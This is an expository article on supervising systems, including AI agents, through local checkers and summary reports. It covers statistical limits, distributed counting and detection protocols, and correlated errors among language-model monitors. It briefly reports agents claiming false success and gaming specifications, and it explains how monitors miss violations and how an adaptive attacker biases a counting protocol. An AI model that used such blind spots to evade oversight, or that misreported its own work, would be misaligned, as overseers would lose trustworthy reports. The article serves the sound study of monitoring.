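# Supervising learned systems through local checks and summary reports

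## What it means to supervise a system through local reports

In supervision through local reports, a central party judges a system's behaviour mainly from what people or programs closer to the system have read and passed on. For example, a bank's security team might rely on a small program on each server that reads the login records and reports the number of failed attempts. Similarly, a company that runs thousands of AI agents (language models that act through tools over many steps) might have another language model read their transcripts and send back a label or a few sentences.

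Supervision through local reports involves three roles. The *monitored system* is the one whose behaviour is in question. A *local checker*, which may be a program, a model, a person or a company, reads the *raw record* in one place. The raw record is the full log of what happened there, before anyone selects from it or shortens it. The *supervisor* must decide whether some *condition* holds, for example that no agent has gone outside its assigned task, and sees mainly *reports*. A report is whatever the checker sends up, whether a bit, a number, a label or a text.

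### Why supervisors do not read everything

The simplest reason to supervise a system through local reports is that it can produce more records than people can read. According to the trade outlet IT Brief Australia, OpenAI says an automated monitor covered tens of millions of the company's internal coding trajectories (records of an agent's steps on a task) in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers. At one minute each, even ten million trajectories would take one full-time reader about 83 years. Limited bandwidth can be another reason. *Energy Constrained Hierarchical Underwater Monitoring via Local Multi-Agent RAG* (2026) describes a low-bandwidth underwater station that processes its video on site and transmits compact summaries when a satellite or acoustic link is available.

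The effort of supervision is a related but separate issue, because reading more does not reliably mean checking more. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that step-by-step approval interrupts long tasks, and that constant prompts tire people and lead them to approve steps superficially.

Projects may limit the data they keep to protect privacy, or withhold logs because they are proprietary. *DIMES* describes a project that measures the internet using software agents on its users' computers. The project keeps only necessary facts about each agent, such as its reliability and capabilities. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) present a public test collection. Members of the team had watched coding agents misbehave in production but could not release the proprietary logs, so they had language models generate new trajectories patterned on real incidents.

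If there are too many raw records to read, or reading them all would cost too much, the supervisor can still do a *spot check*, which means comparing the report with the raw record in a sample of cases. Even spot checks may be impossible if the records are private or secret.

### A report is a function of the record

Mathematically, a report is a function f of the raw record x. The checker reads x and sends the supervisor f(x), which is nearly always much smaller than x. Many different records therefore share the same report, and a supervisor who has only the report cannot tell those records apart.

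A server would correctly report "three failed logins" both for three failures within a minute, which may come from a program guessing passwords, and for three within a month, which probably come from an employee mistyping. More careful analysis at the centre cannot distinguish the two cases, because the server never sent the times of the attempts. A different f could distinguish them, such as the largest number of failures in any one minute, but it will give the same value for other records that the plain count distinguished.

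*When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper example from a simulated relief operation. Three actors work on a task, and the objective changes partway through. The report on each run records whether the team succeeded, how many required tasks it completed, and how many actors acknowledged the change. In all three runs, actor A receives and acknowledges the new objective. In the first, A then continues with the old work. In the second, a teammate who never received the notice continues with the old work. In the third, an actor attempts a forbidden shortcut and the simulator blocks it. The report is the same each time: failure, zero tasks, one acknowledgment. Yet the runs call for different responses, since the first points to an actor that ignores instructions, the second to a broken communication link, and the third to an attempt at something prohibited. Kim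 and colleagues built these runs by hand, so they show that different failures can produce the same report, but not how often this happens.

### When a report loses nothing

Statisticians call a report *sufficient* for a question when someone who has only the report can answer the question as well as someone who has the whole record. A report can be sufficient for one question and not for another. For example, the count of failed logins is sufficient for telling whether there were more than two failures this month, but nearly useless for telling whether anyone was guessing passwords.

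Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested how well agents can answer two kinds of question by reporting probabilities. In a monitoring task, three language-model agents each saw a sensor reading that was right 70% of the time and reported how probable they thought a given state of a machine was. The sensors erred independently, and combining the reports with a standard formula gave exactly the same answer as the raw readings would have in all 32 patterns. The other task was about whether deliveries matched orders. In a simple version, one agent knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Asked for the probability of a match, each agent correctly answers 50%, whatever it has seen. Both reports are accurate, but together they give no information about whether the types match, while sharing the types themselves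 would settle the question. In a fuller version that added capacity and temperature, pooling the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, and forwarding the specifications gave 60. A condition that depends on how two places relate can therefore fail even when every local report is accurate.

The general limit is the *data-processing inequality*: processing a record can preserve or destroy information about a question, but it cannot create any. Let C stand for whether the condition holds, X for the raw record, and I for mutual information, a measure of how much knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

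I(C; f(X)) ≤ I(C; X)

with equality exactly when the report is sufficient for C. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to safety tests of AI models: no relabelling or aggregation of the results can raise the evidence they carry. For a supervisor it means that a model which condenses a thousand summaries into one page cannot restore what the summaries dropped. Someone has to go back to the logs.

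However, the inequality is easy to over-apply. It covers only what the checker computes from the record, so a checker who also knows that the employee in question is on leave can add information. It also concerns the information present in a message, which a reader may fail to extract. Chu and Shen gave one model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form and asked for a single entry. It answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases. When the holder of the table received the question first and sent only the relevant entry, the score was 25 of 25. The model reading the full table also scored 25 when it was allowed more reasoning. A short report can therefore serve a supervisor better than the full record, provided the checker knew what the supervisor would ask.

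According to *DIMES*, processing data on users' machines reduces both the traffic to the centre and the computing load there, but raw data can expose problems that nobody had in mind when planning the experiment. The project also stored its raw data. Keeping this record, even if almost nobody reads it, allows a supervisor to ask new questions later.

### How often reports are wrong

A report can also be mistaken. Yes-or-no reports have two error rates. The *miss rate* is the share of real violations that the check failed to report. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that the check reported as violations. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for 22 language models used as checkers and found that models with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54).

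The miss rate is hard to measure outside a test, because its denominator includes violations that nobody found. OpenAI's claim that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported is some evidence of a low miss rate, but only for the kinds of violation that employees notice. Even a measured miss rate can make a checker look better than it is if it counts only whether each run was flagged, not what triggered the alert. Felicia and colleagues tested 847 hand-written rules that together flagged 86% of the harmful runs, a miss rate of 14%, but more than three quarters of the alerts fired on harmless code before any violation took place.

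The false-alarm rate also misleads people when violations are rare. Suppose a checker reads 100,000 sessions, of which 100 contain a violation, and its miss rate and false-alarm rate are both 5%. It catches 95 violations but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless sessions, so fewer than 2% of its 5,090 alerts are real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

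Ignoring this effect is called the *base-rate fallacy*, and test sets can encourage it. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, such as the one Yang and colleagues built, 95% of the same checker's alerts would be true. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) instead computes precision, the share of alerts that are true, as if 8% of cases were violations, and calls a checker informative only if its precision is at least 70%. The checker in the example would reach 62% and fail. Even 8% may be too high, because it is the rate of malicious user requests, used in place of the unknown rate of misbehaviour by models.

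### What a clean spot check proves

Spot checks can be used to estimate how high the error rate of the reports may be, but people tend to read too much into a clean result. Suppose the supervisor draws n reports at random, compares each with its raw record and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the probability of a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. At 95% confidence, then, the error rate may still be as high as about 3/n, which is the *rule of three*. Under this rule, it takes 300 clean checks to bound the error rate at 1%; Kaur's exact calculation for AI tests gives 299. The rule has a long history in medicine, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its regulatory use to bound the risk of side effects that no trial participant had.

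A published "0%" gives no bound on the error rate unless the number of checks is also reported. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out this omission in its audit of AI developers' reported results. The bound also assumes that the reviewer would recognise an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives two questions to ask about any count of zero, and one is how thorough the detection was. If the reviewer notices only half of the errors, 300 clean checks are still consistent with an error rate of about 2%.

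The rule of three, applied to random reports, bounds errors as a share of all reports, not the miss rate, which is the share of violations that go undetected. If one session in a thousand contains a violation, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none, and would then provide no information about misses. To bound the miss rate at 1%, the supervisor needs about 300 known violations, all of them caught. Staff can stage these violations, and many of OpenAI's moderate-severity alerts came from deliberate internal tests, but staged violations may be easier to spot than real ones.

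### When the monitored system is learned

All of this applies to a login server as much as to a language model. But a *learned system*, whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than hand-written rules, is harder to supervise in several ways.

An engineer who supervises a hand-written program can take the conditions to check from its specification. If the specification allows five login attempts, a sixth is a fault. No written specification lists what a trained model will do, so whoever writes the conditions has to guess which violations to check for. Yang and colleagues note that the loopholes a model may find in a task are hard to anticipate. They also trained a small checker model on known violations of safety and permission rules in code, which reduced its miss rate on that category from 0.59 to 0.00. The training did not carry over to unfamiliar violations. On coding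 tasks where a model had gamed the specification, the checker's miss rate rose to 0.86.

Three hundred clean spot checks are evidence about the version of the system they covered, but further training can change the system afterward. If that training rewards good results on the check, the system may learn to pass without meeting the condition the check is meant to verify.

The monitored system may also write the report itself. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) documents agents that claimed success while the state of their environment showed failure. A separate model that does the checking may be similar enough to the monitored system to make the same mistake on the same case. Nobody can write down f for a language model that summarises transcripts, as they could for a counting program by reading its code, so the supervisor has to estimate from samples what the model tends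 to leave out.

Five questions bring out the strengths and weaknesses of any arrangement of this kind:

1. What condition does the supervisor want checked?
2. Who sees the raw record?
3. What does the checker report?
4. What does the report lose?
5. How would anyone notice a wrong report?

For the login counter, the condition to check is that nobody is guessing passwords. A program on each server reads the log and reports only a count, leaving out the times and account names. Somebody can discover a wrong count only by opening a log and counting again.

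## Counting events across many sites

If the local checkers only have to count events, the supervisor can have a proof that an alarm will go off on time, rather than an estimated miss rate. Computer scientists call this kind of problem *distributed monitoring*. In the standard model, k *sites* each receive their own stream of events, and a central coordinator tracks a quantity that depends on all the streams. The coordinator is the supervisor, and each site's counting program is a local checker. The goal is to send as few messages as possible, because bandwidth is limited and radio messages drain sensors' batteries.

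### The countdown problem

Cormode's *Continuous Distributed Monitoring* illustrates the simplest case, the countdown problem, with an alarm that should go off once 10,000 vehicles have passed a set of road sensors. Sending one message per vehicle solves it, but takes 10,000 messages.

Suppose a supervisor needs to detect when ten sites have counted 10,000 events in total. The total cannot reach 10,000 before at least one site has counted 1,000, so no site needs to send anything until its own count reaches 1,000. At the first signal, the supervisor polls all the sites and restarts the procedure with the number of events remaining. This method is correct but slow, because one busy site can trigger the first poll after only 1,000 events, and each poll is guaranteed to reduce the number remaining by only a tenth. Reducing it to ten can take about 66 polls and some 2,000 messages.

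A better method is for each site to signal every 500 events and for the supervisor to wait for ten signals before polling. Ten signals account for 5,000 events, and each site may have counted up to 499 more since its last signal. While the supervisor has exactly ten signals, the total is therefore between 5,000 and 9,990, so the alarm is not yet due, but at least half the events needed to trigger it have occurred. The supervisor then polls the sites for their exact counts and restarts on the remainder. If the poll finds 7,000 events, 3,000 remain and the new quota is 150 per site.

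Let R be the remainder at the start of a round, q = R/(2k) the quota, and c the number of signals so far. Each of the k sites has fewer than q events that it has not yet signalled, so fewer than (c + k)q events have occurred in the round. While c is at most k, this means fewer than 2kq = R events have occurred. The proof holds regardless of which sites receive the events or when. Samoladas and Garofalakis use the same argument for a more general protocol in *Functional Geometric Monitoring for Distributed Streams*.

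Each round takes 40 messages: ten to announce the quota, ten signals from the sites, ten requests for exact counts and ten replies. Suppose every round ends as early as it can. With quotas rounded down, the remainder falls from 10,000 to 5,000, 2,500, 1,250, 630, 320, 160, 80, 40 and 20. After these nine rounds the quota is a single event, so the sites report each of the last 20 events as it happens. With ten more messages to announce that last quota, the total is 390 messages instead of 10,000. The number of messages grows roughly as k log(τ/k), where τ is the alarm level, so an alarm at ten million events would need only about ten more rounds. If an alarm anywhere between 9,000 and 10,000 is good enough, the supervisor can stop after at most four rounds.

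The sites' reports leave out when each event happened and what it was, but they are sufficient for a condition on the total.

### Alarms on a sum

An alarm on a total can also expose activity that looks harmless at every site. In *Communication-Efficient Tracking of Distributed Cumulative Triggers*, Huang, Garofalakis and colleagues consider botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers under an attacker's control. If each computer opens a moderate number of connections to the same victim, the attack stands out only in the total. In their *distributed trigger*, the supervisor decides how precisely each machine must report, and the machine sends an update only when its local filter requires one.

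Network traffic comes in bursts, so the designers did not want an alarm every time the sum briefly exceeded a limit C. They also wanted to catch a small excess that lasts for a long time. Their alarm goes off when the number of events in a time window of any length T exceeds C·T by more than a set tolerance. Instead of checking every window, the supervisor can simulate a queue that fills at the rate of the events and drains at rate C. The queue overflows exactly when some window meets the alarm condition.

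On data from intrusion detectors on PlanetLab, a research network of computers around the world, the system typically reached around 98% accuracy while sending less than 20% of the measurements. Unlike the countdown, it makes mistakes, but it guarantees that two error rates stay below levels the operator chooses. These are the miss rate and the share of alarms that are false, which is different from the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. Even a correct alarm on the sum does not establish an attack, because a sudden rush of ordinary visitors can look the same.

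### Conditions that do not split

The countdown works because a limit on a sum can be divided into a limit for each site. If ten sites each stay below 1,000, the total stays below 10,000. Many other conditions have no such local limits.

Let x be the share of a site's logins that come from outside the company, and let f(x) = x(1 − x), which measures how mixed the logins are. It is 0 when they are all of one kind and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they are half and half. Suppose two equally busy sites have shares 0 and 1, and the supervisor wants f of the average share to stay at or below 0.2. If each site applies this limit to its own share, both compute f = 0 and pass. But the average share is 0.5, and f(0.5) = 0.25, which exceeds the limit. A stricter local limit would not help, because 0 is the lowest value f can take. The local test can also raise false alarms. If the shares are 0 and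 0.5, the second site computes 0.25 and fails, although the average share is 0.25 and f(0.25) = 0.1875, which is within the limit.

A similar problem arises with conditions about the order of events. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (El-Hokayem and Falcone, 2018) cites the formula "a happens infinitely often, and a does not happen infinitely often". A checker can reject the whole formula immediately because it contradicts itself. If a designer gives each half to a different checker, neither can ever reach a verdict, because a finite log cannot establish whether something will happen infinitely often.

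### Geometric monitoring

*Geometric monitoring* is a general way to find local tests for conditions that do not split. It applies when the condition is a limit on a function f of the average of the sites' values. Each value may be a number or a long list of numbers, such as the amount of each type of traffic. The procedure has five steps.

1. The supervisor works out the *safe region*, which contains every average that satisfies the condition. In the example it consists of shares up to about 0.276 and shares from about 0.724 upward.
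2. The supervisor collects the current values from all sites and sends their average, e, back to them.
3. Each site tracks its *drift*, the change in its own value since then. If site i has drifted by Δᵢ, it computes the point pᵢ = e + Δᵢ.
4. The site draws a ball that has the line from e to pᵢ as its diameter, and tests whether the whole ball lies in the safe region.
5. If it does, the site stays silent. Otherwise the site reports a local violation.

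In one dimension the ball is the interval between e and pᵢ. Suppose both sites had a share of 0.1 at the last update, so e = 0.1. One then moves to 0 and the other to 1. The first site tests the interval from 0 to 0.1 and finds it safe. The second tests the interval from 0.1 to 1, which includes 0.5, and reports a violation. The simple local test missed this case because it checked only where the site had ended up.

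The sites can rely on these tests because the true average, v, always lies in at least one of the balls. The average of the drifts is the change in the average, so the points pᵢ average to v. A point v lies in the ball with diameter from e to pᵢ exactly when the angle at v between e and pᵢ is at least 90 degrees, or in symbols when

(e − v) · (pᵢ − v) ≤ 0.

The left-hand side, averaged over all sites, is (e − v) · (v − v) = 0. The products therefore cannot all be positive, so v lies in at least one ball. If every site finds its ball safe, v is safe too, although no site can compute v.

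A local violation means only that the average *might* have left the safe region. In the version Cormode describes, the site then broadcasts its current value, and its drift returns to zero. All sites update e, which may cause further violations.

Alfassi, Gabel and colleagues, in *A Distance-Based Scheme for Reducing Bandwidth in Distributed Geometric Monitoring*, describe a common variant that responds to violations with less communication. Each site tests whether its point pᵢ lies in a fixed *convex* part of the safe region, meaning a part without holes or dents. The average of points in a convex set always stays in the set, so the condition again holds whenever no site reports a violation. When a site does report one, the supervisor polls a few other sites to see whether their values balance it. Suppose e is 0.1 and one site moves to 0.4 while the other stays at 0.1. The average, 0.25,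 is safe. The supervisor can then have the first site subtract 0.15 from its point in future tests and the second add 0.15, and both stop reporting. The supervisor collects all the values and starts again only if it finds no such balance.

According to Alfassi and colleagues, such false alarms are frequent, and resolving them can require sites to send long lists of numbers. They propose that each site instead send one number, its distance from the edge of the convex region, which is negative if the site is inside. If these distances sum to zero or less, the average is inside. The sum can also be positive when the average is inside, so the supervisor sometimes has to ask for the full values.

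Geometric monitoring provably detects every violation of the monitored condition, but Samoladas and Garofalakis report that nobody has proved a limit on how many messages it sends, even for streams in which counts only rise. In their variant, each site converts its drift into a single number, chosen so that the condition holds as long as the numbers sum to zero or less. The sites then run the countdown protocol on that sum, which allows guaranteed limits on the number of messages for some problems.

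### What a running total costs

A supervisor may want to see a running total rather than wait for an alarm. An exact total would require a message for every event, so the usual aim is to estimate it within a relative error ε, such as 1%.

In a simple deterministic protocol, each site sends its count whenever the count has grown by a factor of 1 + ε since its last report. The reported counts and their sum are then accurate to within a relative error of ε. For k sites and N total events, this takes on the order of (k/ε) log N messages, and no deterministic protocol can do better by more than a constant factor.

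A randomised protocol needs only on the order of (√k/ε) log N, as Huang, Yi and Zhang (2011) showed in *Randomized Algorithms for Tracking Distributed Count, Frequencies, and Ranks*. With 100 sites, this cuts the number of messages by a factor of about ten, ignoring constants. At each event, a site sends its current count with a small probability p. The supervisor estimates the site's count as

last reported count − 1 + 1/p.

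The added term accounts for the events since the last report, which number 1/p − 1 on average. Each estimate is correct on average and has a standard deviation of at most 1/p. If the errors at the k sites are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is at most √k/p rather than k/p. Setting p = √k/(εn), where n is the current total, makes this bound equal to εn.

For example, with 100 sites, a million events so far and a target error of 1%, p is 1 in 1,000. Each site's estimate is typically off by up to about 1,000 events, and the total by about 10,000.

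The saving depends on several conditions:

- The supervisor must be able to send messages to the sites, because p has to fall as the total grows. If messages can only go from the sites to the supervisor, randomisation saves nothing beyond a constant factor.
- The number of sites must be at most 1/ε². Otherwise the cost has an additional term of order k log N.
- Messages must arrive instantly.
- The guarantee is that the estimate is within ε with probability 0.9 at any one moment, and that moment must not depend on the protocol's random choices. A guarantee for all moments at once requires several copies of the protocol.

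Totals take unusually little communication to track. Local counts are not enough to find the number of *different* accounts that logged in anywhere, because two sites may have seen the same account. Woodruff and Zhang (2011), in *Tight Bounds for Distributed Functional Monitoring*, proved that estimating such a number across k sites with relative error ε takes on the order of k/ε² bits, up to logarithmic factors, even if the supervisor needs it only once, at the end. Samoladas and Garofalakis note that when counts can fall as well as rise, hardly any method improves in the worst case on sending all the data to the centre, even for a simple counter.

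### When events depend on the estimate

The randomised protocol's guarantee also assumes that the sequence of events was fixed before the protocol made any random choices. This assumption fails under *adaptive input*, where the monitored system's behaviour depends on what earlier checks reported. *Adversarially Robust Distributed Count Tracking via Partial Differential Privacy* (Xiong, Zhu and Huang, 2023) points out that this can happen without anyone intending it, because an estimate that feeds into a larger system can change the environment that produces the next events. Examples would be a scheduler that reacts to a published load figure and a learned system whose training was influenced by monitoring results.

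Deterministic protocols are safe from this problem. If an adaptive strategy could make one fail, replaying the same events as a fixed list would make it fail again, which contradicts the proof for fixed lists. The countdown therefore works unchanged against adaptive input. A randomised protocol behaves differently on each run, so this argument does not apply.

In *A Simple and Robust Protocol for Distributed Counting*, Cohen, Shechner and Stemmer (2025) found an adaptive strategy that defeats the protocol of Huang, Yi and Zhang. An attacker who sees only the published estimate sends events to one site until the estimate changes, then moves to the next, cycling through the sites.

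The estimate changes when the current site reports its count. At that moment the reported count is exactly right, but the supervisor still adds 1/p − 1 for events since the report. Normally this correction is right on average, because an unknown number of events has followed the last report. Here the attacker has made sure that none follow. Each site that the attacker has left is therefore overestimated by 1/p − 1, and since all these errors have the same sign, they add up instead of cancelling. With k − 1 idle sites the bias is about

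(k − 1)/p ≈ k · εn/√k = √k · εn,

or √k times the target error. In the example with 100 sites, each idle site contributes 999 events that never happened. The total is too high by nearly 99,000, or about 10% instead of 1%. One trip around all the sites takes about 100,000 events.

This calculation keeps p fixed. In the real protocol, p falls as the total grows, and the supervisor randomly adjusts the stored counts to match. Cohen and colleagues prove that a bias of the same order still remains. The constant in their proof is small, so the theorem guarantees a large error only for a very large number of sites. Their simulations with 64 and 256 sites are better evidence of the practical effect, and they showed a persistent bias larger than the theorem guaranteed.

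### A protocol without memory

Xiong and colleagues had already built a protocol that withstands adaptive input. It adds random noise to hide when each site reports, using techniques from *differential privacy* that are normally used to hide individual people's data. The noise makes the protocol more complicated and somewhat less efficient. It also protects only against an attacker who sees nothing but the published estimates, not one who can read the messages between the sites and the supervisor.

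Cohen and colleagues found a simpler repair. At the start of each round, the supervisor collects exact counts from all sites, adds them up to get n₀, and announces a probability p of about √k/(εn₀). At every event, the site makes a fresh random draw and with probability p sends the message "1". The supervisor's estimate is

n₀ + B/p,

where B is the number of such messages since the round began. After k messages, a new round starts.

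In this protocol, each message represents the events that led up to it, on average 1/p of them, and the supervisor adds nothing for events that may have happened since. An attacker therefore gains nothing by ceasing to send events to a site just after it reports. More generally, every event has the same chance of producing a message, regardless of which site receives it or what happened there before. The supervisor uses only the total n₀ and the number B, neither of which depends on how the events were divided among the sites. The attacker can therefore do no better than to send every event to the first site, which is a fixed sequence, so a proof for fixed sequences is enough. The argument holds even if the attacker can read every message and every site's memory, as long as future random draws remain unpredictable.

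The estimate is as accurate as before. The gaps between messages vary randomly around 1/p, so after k messages the estimate is typically off by about √k/p, or εn₀. The next round starts from an exact count, which removes this error. In the example, a round lasts about 100,000 events and takes about 400 messages. Total communication is again of order (√k/ε) log N when ε is at most about 1/√k. In the simulations, the new protocol performed about as well as the old one on ordinary streams and stayed accurate under attack.

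The basic guarantee still applies only to one moment chosen in advance, so someone who watches the estimate could wait until it is unusually far off and act then. Cohen and colleagues also prove a stronger version, which requires somewhat more messages but keeps the error within ε at all moments with high probability. A supervisor whose decisions depend on the estimate needs this version.

### What the proofs assume about the sites

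In all of this work, the attacker controls the events but not the checkers. Xiong and colleagues let their adversary choose each event and the site that receives it, while the sites follow the protocol. El-Hokayem and Falcone explicitly assume that none of their monitors is malicious, that no message contains wrong information, and that every message eventually arrives.

These assumptions matter because the protocols save messages by having the supervisor draw conclusions from a site's silence. If one of the ten sites in the countdown crashes or hides its events, it could receive all 10,000 of them while the supervisor gets no messages, just as on a day with few events. In the protocol of Cohen and colleagues, a dishonest site can raise the estimate by 1/p with each false "1" it sends, which is 1,000 events in the example.

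The proofs also assume that each site recognises events correctly. This is easy for failed logins, but deciding whether an AI agent went beyond its assigned task takes judgement, and sites will sometimes get it wrong. If all the sites miss the same tenth of such events, an alarm set for 10,000 goes off only after about 11,100 have occurred, and even a correct protocol cannot reveal the delay.

The polls do allow one check that takes little effort. In the first round of the countdown, a site that has sent three signals must hold between 1,500 and 1,999 events, so an answer outside that range means that a message was lost or a count is wrong. A site that leaves the same events out of both its signals and its answers will pass this check, and only a spot check can catch the omission.

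## Sensors that send one bit each

The counting protocols assume that each site recognises an event when one occurs. *Decentralised detection* is a theory for sites that cannot be sure. Each local checker, here called a sensor, gets a noisy reading that depends on whether there is a violation, and sends the supervisor one bit. The supervisor has to decide from the bits alone whether there is a violation. Engineers can calculate how much accuracy is lost by sending one bit instead of the full reading, by comparing the error rates of the best possible decisions in each case.

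According to *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007), the field of distributed detection grew in the 1980s around radar networks, which were designed to compress data locally because sending it was expensive.

### The best bit to send

Suppose that either everything is normal (H₀) or there is a violation (H₁). A sensor with reading y should base its bit on the *likelihood ratio*

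L(y) = P(y | H₁) / P(y | H₀),

and send a 1 when L(y) exceeds some threshold. A high reading does not always have a high ratio. An intruder might make a server send far more traffic than usual or, by shutting down its services, far less. L(y) is then high at both extremes, and the best bit means "unusual" rather than "high".

To see why a threshold is best, hold fixed the rules of the other sensors and of the supervisor. Sending a 1 instead of a 0 raises the probability of an alarm by some amount a if everything is normal, and by some amount b if there is a violation. Sending a 1 therefore makes a wrong decision less likely when

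P(H₁ | y) · b > P(H₀ | y) · a,

which by Bayes' rule is the same as

L(y) > a · P(H₀) / (b · P(H₁)).

The right-hand side is a fixed number, and so serves as the threshold, only if a and b do not depend on y. This requires the readings to be *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether there is a violation, one sensor's reading gives no further information about another's. In *Decentralized Detection*, Tsitsiklis credits the original proof, for two sensors, to Tenney and Sandell in 1981 and gives a version for any number of sensors.

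### Choosing thresholds together

The amounts a and b depend on what the other sensors send, so the best threshold for one sensor depends on the thresholds of the rest. Suppose two sensors have readings that average −1 when everything is normal and +1 when there is a violation, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the two cases are equally likely. A single sensor does best with a threshold of 0, and is then wrong 15.9% of the time. If both sensors use this threshold, the supervisor is still wrong 15.9% of the time, because the second bit either agrees with the first or leaves a tie.

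The supervisor does better by raising both thresholds to 0.54 and sounding the alarm if either sensor sends a 1.

| What the supervisor receives | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| One bit from each sensor, threshold 0 | 15.9% |
| One bit from each sensor, threshold 0.54 | 11.2% |
| Both full readings | 7.9% |

A sensor with the higher threshold is worse on its own, missing 32% of violations and erring 19% of the time overall. But two such sensors both miss a violation only about 10% of the time, and the higher threshold keeps false alarms low. A supervisor who tests checkers one at a time and keeps the best settings for each could therefore end up with a worse system.

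Even identical sensors may need different thresholds, as Tsitsiklis (1988) showed in *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, and this makes the best design hard to compute. If 30 sensors all have different thresholds, the exact error probability is a sum over more than a billion patterns of bits. If they share a threshold, only the number of 1s matters, and the sum has 31 terms. Tsitsiklis also proved that a shared threshold is good enough for large networks, because the error probability still falls exponentially at the best possible rate as sensors are added. With more than two hypotheses, the sensors may need to divide into groups with different rules, up to one group for each pair of hypotheses.

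### How much one bit loses

The standard measure of the loss assumes that readings are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and that a violation moves their mean from 0 to a small amount δ. The strength of the evidence is the squared shift in the average report, divided by the variance of that average. The average of N full readings shifts by δ and has variance σ²/N, so the strength is Nδ²/σ².

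Now let each sensor send only the sign of its reading. Normally half of the bits are 1. A violation raises this share by about δ times the height of the bell curve at its peak, which is 1/(σ√(2π)). If δ is a tenth of σ, for example, the share rises from 50% to 54%. The share of 1s among N sensors has a variance of 1/(4N), so the strength of the evidence is

(δ² / 2πσ²) · 4N = (2/π) · Nδ²/σ².

A sign bit therefore keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the reading. To make up for the loss, the supervisor needs π/2 times as many sensors, so 157 one-bit sensors can replace 100 that send full readings.

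This loss assumes the best threshold. A sensor that sends a 1 only when its reading is more than two standard deviations above normal keeps just 13% of the information about a small shift, so the supervisor would need nearly eight times as many sensors as with full readings. A checker that flags only glaring cases is therefore poor at detecting a slight change that affects many places. Adding a second bit allows four levels instead of two and, if the levels are well chosen, keeps 88% of the information.

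### Many short reports or a few long ones

If the supervisor can receive only a fixed number of bits, longer reports mean fewer sensors. With a limit of 100 bits, 100 one-bit sensors provide as much evidence about a small shift as 64 full readings. Fifty two-bit sensors provide as much as 44 full readings, and 25 four-bit sensors provide less than 25 full readings would.

Chamberland and Veeravalli studied this trade-off in *Decentralized detection in sensor networks* (2003), for wireless sensors that share a channel of limited capacity. For signals in Gaussian noise, identical one-bit sensors are the best choice as the network grows. Any longer report uses at least two bits and cannot contain more information than the full reading, so if one bit carries more than half of that information, two one-bit sensors beat one sensor with a longer report. Gaussian noise meets this condition because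 the share of the information that a sign bit keeps falls from 64% towards 50% as the shift grows, but stays above 50%.

The result assumes that more sensors are available and that each takes its own reading. Giving the same transcript to a second language model gives the supervisor another judgment of the same evidence, which is as good as another sensor only if the two models' errors are independent.

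### When checkers fail together

Independent checkers can be very effective in combination. Suppose that ten checkers each miss 20% of violations, and that the supervisor investigates whenever at least one of them raises a flag. If they err independently, all ten miss a violation with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. (The price is more false alarms. If each checker also flags 5% of harmless cases, at least one of them will flag about 40%.)

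Now suppose that all ten checkers miss the same 5% of violations, perhaps because those violations look like routine maintenance. Each checker still misses 20% overall, so it misses about 16% of the other violations. The chance that all ten miss any given one of those is about one in a hundred million, but the combined miss rate is 5%. Adding another ninety checkers with the same weakness would leave it at 5%. Testing each checker on its own would not reveal the problem, because its miss rate is 20% in both scenarios.

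Majority voting has a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses models whose success on a question depends partly on a factor common to all of them. If each model has accuracy α and their underlying scores have correlation ρ, then even with infinitely many models the majority is wrong with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are 80% accurate and have a correlation of 0.5, this floor is about 12%.

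The simple threshold rule also relies on conditional independence. Without that independence, Tsitsiklis notes, finding the best rules is NP-hard even for two sensors, so probably no method can do it efficiently in general.

### Evidence that language models share errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, which excludes agreement on correct answers. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

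Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The measure is also not useful for yes-or-no verdicts, because two wrong answers on the same case are always identical. The relevant question there is whether the models are wrong on the same cases.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers both. It compares how often two models agree, c, with how often they would agree if they were independent and equally accurate, e:

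κ = (c − e) / (1 − e).

κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.46. The full version uses the probabilities that models assign to each option instead of only their top choices.

The team divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend, even after accounting for shared developers. If this trend continues, the checkers that score best when tested individually will be the most likely to fail together.

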